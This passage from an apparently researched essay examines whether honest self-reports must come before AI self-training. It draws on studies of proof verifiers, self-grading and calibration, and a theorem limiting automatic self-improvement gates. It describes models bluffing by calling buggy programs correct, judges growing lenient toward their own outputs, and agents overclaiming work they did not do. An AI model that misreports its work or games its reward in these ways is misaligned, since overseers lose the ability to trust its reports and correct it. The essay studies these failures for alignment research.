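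The search also gives the best evidence that the model can recognise its failures. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, only four of the 24 in the three contests, the generator typically identified real flaws in its own work. This is still very different from the USA olympiad, where models greatly overrated their own proofs.

The test of self-grades is less conclusive. The generator made 32 separate attempts at each of the 31 proposed olympiad problems, revising each proof up to seven times and stopping early if it gave itself a perfect score. The researchers then chose the proof with the highest self-grade for each problem, and these proofs scored significantly higher than the average. But the scores came from a majority vote among 32 analyses by DeepSeek's final verifier. The test therefore shows that the generator could predict a verifier's score,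 which it had been trained to do. If both missed a flaw in a proof, the generator's high self-grade would have wrongly counted as accurate.

### How reliable are such verifiers?

A later experiment suggests how much a related judge can overrate these proofs. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for 30 advanced olympiad-style problems, using 64 grading attempts. The judge had been trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's proof data and reward method, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Its average score was 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from human experts. When the researchers instead gave a proof 0 if any attempt gave it 0, the score fell to 57.7%, closer to the experts' figure.

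*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that verifiers are especially likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. *QED* (2026) describes a proof-writing system whose developers tried using the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker no longer saw the writer's reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws. This is a concern for DeepSeekMath-V2, because each new generator starts from the verifier's weights and each later verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs.

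Sharing weights can also inflate the reward during training. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model learned both to follow instructions and to judge whether it had followed them. The judge could become more lenient towards the model's own responses, raising rewards without any improvement in the responses. This is an early form of self-training collapse. Continuing to train the judge, including on examples with known labels, helped to prevent it.

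*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 888 university-level proofs that experts had analysed. In the last column of the table, a rejection counts only if the model's reasons also agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
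| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best models rejected only a little over half of the invalid proofs for good reasons. The researchers had chosen proofs that were hard to judge, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. On olympiad proofs, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 81% to 85% accuracy across correct and incorrect proofs.

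Kong and colleagues also tested the two main ideas behind DeepSeek's verifier. Rewarding their own verifier for good reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. Later, requiring eight separate readings to approve a proof raised that share from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. These tests used just 94 proofs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

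Requiring judges to agree unanimously doesn't remove all false approvals. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a marking scheme to compare with each attempt. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the attempts that all three models approved. On research-level proofs, where a judge has less information to work from, *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that in a review of 44 proofs, experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of those a model had accepted.

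Learning to solve problems does not necessarily teach a model to check proofs either. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model to solve 19,200 mathematics problems, and the share of proofs in which it correctly judged every step stayed at 48%. Training the same model as a verifier raised that share to 75%. This supports DeepSeek's decision to train verification directly.

### What caused the improvement?

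DeepSeekMath-V2 combines a reward for good proofs, a reward for accurate self-grades, several rounds of verifier training and a large search. Shao and colleagues report no experiment that removes only the self-grading reward, so its contribution is unknown. That reward may have improved the proofs by encouraging the generator to find and fix flaws before finishing, as the researchers intended. It may instead have made only the self-grades more accurate, while the verifier's reward and the search improved the proofs.

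The closest available experiment is in *SVR* (2026), which trains a model to check and revise its responses to questions with known answers. Removing all the rewards for self-checking lowered two measures of average accuracy by 3.5 and 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that rewarding self-assessment can improve the work itself. But the removed rewards covered several things, including calibration and knowing when to stop, and a final answer is much easier to check than a proof.

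DeepSeek's method also depended at first on mathematicians, who scored the initial proofs and analyses. Automatic labels replaced their scores only after the verifier had learned from them. The case therefore shows that a model can apply a standard learned from people to new proofs, at least for a few rounds, but not that it could develop a reliable standard without people.

The generator's grade for its own proof never determined that proof's score either, so the generator couldn't make a worthless proof count as a good one by claiming success.

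## Is honest self-report a precondition for self-training? The argument, premise by premise

Many tasks have no separate verifier like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, and a developer may then have only the model's word that an attempt succeeded. The argument for making that word trustworthy first has four premises:

1. Self-training needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones.
2. Where outside checks are missing or weak, that signal is the model's own report.
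3. The report shares its errors with the answers, so training on it compounds them.
4. Training on the report rewards the model for distorting it.

This four-step argument is a reconstruction from separate lines of research. The nearest published claim is in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, where Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for fully autonomous *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system also improves its ability to improve itself. They use "introspection" to mean a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation.

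Zhang and colleagues start from John von Neumann's work on machines that build copies of themselves. Machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler ones, but those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. A self-copying machine needs a description of itself, and they argue that a fully self-improving model needs one too. A model could have this self-knowledge and still misreport it, so honesty is a further requirement.

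### How good does the signal have to be?

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it requires much less than a trustworthy report. Keeping only the attempts that the model says succeeded improves the data whenever the model claims success more often on correct attempts than on wrong ones. For example, if 30% of its attempts are correct, and it claims success on 70% of those and 60% of the wrong ones, filtering raises the share of correct attempts from 30% to 33%.

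*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this benefit as the *generation-verification gap*, the improvement in a model's outputs when they are weighted by a verifier's judgements. The verifier can be the model itself. The gap shrinks as the model improves. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

Theory can't establish that a model's judgement is good enough. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyses how self-training sharpens a model towards its better responses, but it assumes that the model is a good verifier.

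*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on knights-and-knaves puzzles like those Mohamadi and colleagues used. A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution several times. In a typical setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and as bad if at least 60% rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer the good solutions.

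The 4-billion-parameter version improved from 31.0% to 40.7%, while the 1-billion-parameter version went only from 7.8% to 8.4%. Qi and colleagues estimate that a model must already solve about 30% of these puzzles before the useful part of its judgements outweighs the noise. The first premise therefore sets a minimum, but the 4-billion-parameter version could meet it while still failing most of the puzzles.

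### How far do outside checks reach?

Program tests and proof checkers provide a signal that doesn't depend on the model's report, so the second premise applies only where they can't settle whether the model succeeded. As Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race*, a test can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. If a model calls a faulty program correct and the tests miss the fault, a reward based on those tests will reward the false verdict. A proof checker can confirm success, but only for the statement it receives, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind.

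Skills learned on checkable tasks don't fully make up for this limit. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares two kinds of reward in reinforcement learning, one from a verifier and one from a reward model. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But improvement on open-ended tasks required the reward model, and with a verifier it levelled off whichever prompts the researchers used. These results come from small models and concern skill rather than honesty.

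They also show a gap in the second premise. A reward model is neither a strict check nor the trained model's own report, so a developer who runs out of tests still has other options. Users can also provide outside feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to difficult requests. One error removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted all users instead of only inactive ones. When asked to improve the answers, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with simulated feedback that explained the fix. In real conversations, users' comments raised the rate from 70% to 89%, although the automatic grading of those conversations agreed only weakly with human labels.

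A developer can easily lose this information by letting a model choose between the results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two sets of repaired answers, it preferred the version made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. An outside signal helps self-training only if the model's own judgement can't override it.

### Do answers and reports share their errors?

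A model that gives a wrong answer because it lacks some knowledge may approve the answer for the same reason. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers written by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In each pair, Qwen had fixed a planted error in the answer it wrote with feedback but not in the one it wrote without feedback, so the researchers knew which answer was better.

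| Could Gemini 3 Flash repair the error itself? | Pairs it judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Yes, with or without feedback | 87.7% |
| Only with feedback | 72.2% |

The 15.5-point difference supports the third premise, but some of it may arise because certain errors are hard for every model to detect. Results with other judges help separate the two explanations. On errors that Qwen couldn't repair alone, Qwen picked the better answer 68% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81%, so a more capable judge could detect much of what Qwen missed. On errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't repair alone, both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better answer about 54% of the time, with ties counted as mistakes. Those errors may be hard for models in general, or models from one family may miss the same things.

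The overlap is also only partial. A judge that is right 72% of the time still gives useful information. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on sentences containing invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models could often recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to produce the answers sooner than the ability to recognise them. While a model can recognise answers it can't produce, its judgement can correct its answers.

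This advantage has limits that matter for self-training. Models that had too little exposure to a fact could neither state it nor check it, so a model can't use its own judgement to filter guesses about facts it barely knows. After the researchers changed the answer to an invented question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both answers as correct.

Errors in the judgements may partly cancel out. Querying the judge several times, as Qi and colleagues did, removes errors that come from an unlucky sample. Their comparison with true answers shows how much error remained. The table gives accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on puzzles about two or three people.

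| Source of labels | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round of its own verdicts | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Two rounds of its own verdicts | 43.3% | 20.3% |
| One round of its own verdicts, then one of true answers | 53.2% | 30.2% |

Two rounds with the model's own verdicts produced a little over half the improvement it achieved when the second round used true answers. A third round with its own verdicts reached 44.1% overall but didn't help on the largest puzzles. The errors therefore limited the improvement without reversing it. A larger model, with 12 billion parameters and several rounds of criticism and revision, reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true answers.

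The third premise is therefore too strong as stated. Errors that all push training in the same direction compound, but others can cancel, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judges seem to have made the more dangerous, compounding kind. They tended to prefer changes in style, while feedback led to more changes in substance. If a judge prefers better formatting on every task, a larger batch of tasks won't cancel the bias. The researchers expect the same problem in training, but they tested only finished models.

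### When does training reward a false report?

Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when a reward trains a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model is given a short program and can call it correct or buggy. To call it buggy, the model must supply an input on which the program fails, and software checks that input. Nothing checks the verdict "correct", so a model that bluffs by calling a buggy program correct is always rewarded.

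Suppose the bluff earns a reward of b, an accepted counterexample earns r, and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. Looking for the bug then earns pr on average, which is more than the bluff earns when pr > b. If both rewards are one point and 70% of the counterexamples work, looking for the bug earns an average of 0.7 points, so training favours bluffing. If the reward for a counterexample rises to two points while the bluff still earns one, the average rises to 1.4 points and training favours honesty.

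The researchers tested this rule on two small code models, logic problems, and school mathematics with a reward for abstaining. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant items. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. In nine pairs of runs, one model was rewarded for honest attempts only when a checker accepted them, and the other received the same average reward at random. All nine models with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine with a real checker ended up mostly honest because their attempts succeeded more often as training went on.

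When the ratio was above 1, so that honesty earned more reward, the models trained on random rewards with the right average also stayed honest, but they didn't get better at the task. About 77% of their attempts were valid at the end, compared with 86% or 87% for models trained with a real checker.

Training on a report rewards distortion only under some payoffs, so the fourth premise doesn't always hold. But setting the payoff is difficult. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honest verdicts fell almost to zero before they began to recover. At a ratio of 3, both models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. The developer also needs to know p, which requires a way to check at least some of the model's attempts.

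The problem is smaller for a report that people read but don't use in the reward. On the logic problems, a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe to read the true answer from the model's internal activations, and they never used it in the reward. In ten models that later collapsed into bluffing, the probe still scored the true conclusion above the false one in 92% to 99% of random pairs, so the models still represented the true answer after they had stopped reporting it.

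With its original cut-off, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the false conclusions as true, so a developer would need some known answers to reset the cut-off before using it. The probe might also stop working if training rewarded the model based on the probe's readings.

A developer is merely reading a report if it has no effect on what the model learns, for instance if it only helps a person decide which attempts to inspect. If the developer instead uses the report to filter the training data, training favours answers whose faults the report misses, even if no one scores the report and it is cut from the training text. Rewarding the report for its own honesty, as confession training does, works as long as the truth is the easiest account to get the judge to accept.

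### Does honesty training need the answers it is meant to replace?

If false reports are the obstacle, training for honesty seems to be the remedy. One objection is that this is circular, because honesty training would be possible only where self-training doesn't need it. RLCR and the methods that reward abstention trained models on questions with known answers, and DeepSeek trained its verifier on mathematicians' scores. A developer who has the answers to a task can train the model on them directly, so the model's self-reports add little, while a developer without the answers can't tell which self-reports to reward.

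Part of the reply is that many reports can be checked without an answer key. If an agent claims to have read 240 files, its tool records show whether it did. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, found overclaiming in 6.4% of assessments for the best model and 68.2% for the worst. It describes the signal needed to reward honesty as requiring little computation. Weaker performance doesn't fully explain overclaiming, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-luna did almost equally well overall but overclaimed in 32.6% and 9.7% of assessments, respectively.

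These checks can confirm that an agent did the work it describes, but not that the work is right. The results may also depend on the type of work. GPT-5.6-luna had one of the two lowest rates on *K-Bench* but the highest misleading rate on OverclaimBench, which uses large collections of files. The two tests define their measures differently, so these results don't contradict each other, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model that reports honestly on one kind of task will do so on another.

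### Does honesty carry over to tasks no one can check?

The fuller reply to the circularity objection is that a model could learn honesty on tasks with known answers and apply it to tasks without them. The most striking evidence for this is in *Spilling the Beans*, where Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a wrong one. Both times, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

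The researchers next gave the model long tasks that were nothing like the training questions. In one, it had to book travel for visitors under instructions to use only one expensive airline and to keep this goal confidential. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. The F1 score for detecting hidden objectives this way rose from 0 to 0.98.

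This is a large transfer from a small amount of training, but self-training depends on a different kind of report. The hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to disclose text it had been given. Li and colleagues note that the admissions described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. A self-training filter depends on whether an attempt succeeded, which the model may be unable to determine. The experiment also didn't test whether the honesty would last if training continued with a reward for concealment.

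Calibration is a better indicator of whether self-knowledge transfers, and the results are mixed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model's confidence on mathematics alone and tested it on SimpleQA. The model answered few of the questions correctly, but it was about as well calibrated as leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier RLCR results were less encouraging, with average calibration errors of more than 20 points outside the training subject.

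The training method seems to matter. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained by imitation to state its confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on subjects outside its training, with AUROC falling from 65.7% to 61.2%. But when reinforcement learning started from this model, both calibration and ranking improved on average across all five methods tested, including on general reasoning.

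Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to read confidence from models' internal activations. This worked across datasets that called for similar reasoning, but did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents, although training on a varied set of agent tasks gave the best calibration of the methods compared on a test excluded from training.

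Self-training adds a difficulty because the model changes while its reports are in use. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate calibrator learned to judge a model's answers at one stage of training, then judged the same model's answers at other stages. It remained accurate, with an AUROC between 87% and 89%. It also improved the calibration of models trained with other methods, but less consistently for later versions of a model trained with RLCR. Reporting that is accurate at the start may therefore need retraining as the model changes.

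All of these experiments measured transfer on tasks whose answers the researchers knew, since they couldn't have scored the reports otherwise. They show how honesty transfers to tasks new to the model. Whether it also transfers to tasks no one can check depends on how similar those tasks are to the ones tested, and a trivia question left out of training is not much like a research project on which experts disagree.

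### A limit on every automatic gate

Even if training produced a very reliable self-report, there would be a limit on what it could guarantee. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as a program and studies *gates*, automatic procedures that decide whether to replace the agent with a proposed update. A gate must always stop and answer yes or no. It is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. The paper proves that no gate can be both sound and complete for all possible programs.

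Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0. Someone proposes a replacement that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on its own code.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, it scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

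The result also applies to more elaborate gates. If a gate uses random numbers but errs at most a third of the time, a computer could try every possible sequence of random choices and take the more likely verdict, giving a gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad update harder to build, but the update still exists, and an agent can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. A gate with a memory behaves like an ordinary gate at any moment, so some update defeats it too. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

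The result applies to an honest self-report as much as to any other gate. If a model must judge whether each possible update is an improvement, honesty can't make its verdicts both sound and complete, so a precondition that required a correct verdict every time could never be met. But this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that self-improvement fails in practice. A gate can also be sound without being complete, for example by accepting only updates that come with a proof of improvement.

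Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting each program's running time, the number of proposals and the time taken to generate each one. The gate can then run every proposal and compare the scores. The self-referring program is no longer a problem, because running the whole search inside itself would exceed its time limit. But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and repeated updates can raise that score while making the agent worse.

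Suppose an agent solves ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on all of them. Each update makes it fast enough on one task and causes it to fail another.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved slowly | Failed | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the number of tasks solved within the time limit keeps rising, while the total number solved falls by half. No update is designed to fool the gate. An agent could report its rising score accurately each time, and the developer would still not know about the loss. Moser and colleagues suggest occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. The agent's reports would reveal it sooner if they also listed the tasks it could no longer solve after each update, but the agent would have to know about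 them.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that self-training needs trustworthy self-reports could mean that self-training always needs them, that it needs them only where outside checks aren't possible, or that they are helpful but not necessary.

Not all self-training requires honest self-reports. Majority-vote training has improved models for hundreds of steps without using self-reports at all. Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model improved with verdicts that were clearly unreliable. Both methods eventually stopped helping, and long majority-vote runs collapsed, so these examples show only that self-training can work for a while without trustworthy reports.

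The claim that honest self-reports help self-training is well supported but weak. Better reports make training data cleaner and direct human reviewers to the work that needs checking. But reporting a problem doesn't give a model the ability to fix it. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents reviewed their own two research papers and raised many of the problems that expert reviewers later raised. The agents didn't find creative ways to address these problems, and the experts rejected both papers.

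The intermediate claim, that self-training needs trustworthy reports where outside checks run out, is the most plausible, but it should be qualified. In those cases, training needs an accurate signal, which might come from the model's own statement or from a second model, users' comments, agreement among attempts or a probe. Each of these alternatives can fail. If none of them can catch an error, only the model's statement is left, and it has to be accurate enough for the difficulty of the task.

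The second change is to the word "first", because honesty training doesn't have to be complete before self-training starts. DeepSeek improved its verifier and its generator in turn, after mathematicians had supplied the first scores. But some evidence suggests that an early start helps. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic problems, at first rewarding only verdicts with valid proof, and then switched to a reward that made bluffing more attractive. The model stayed at least 67% honest. Without the earlier training, the same model fell to between 4% and 15% honest under the second reward and recovered only partly.

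Researchers could test the intermediate claim directly with hard problems whose answers they keep hidden. They would train one copy of a model on easier problems, rewarding it for honest reports, and give another copy the same amount of training without that reward. Each copy would then train itself on the hard problems, using only its own reports to select data. The researchers would then use the hidden answers to check which copy had improved.
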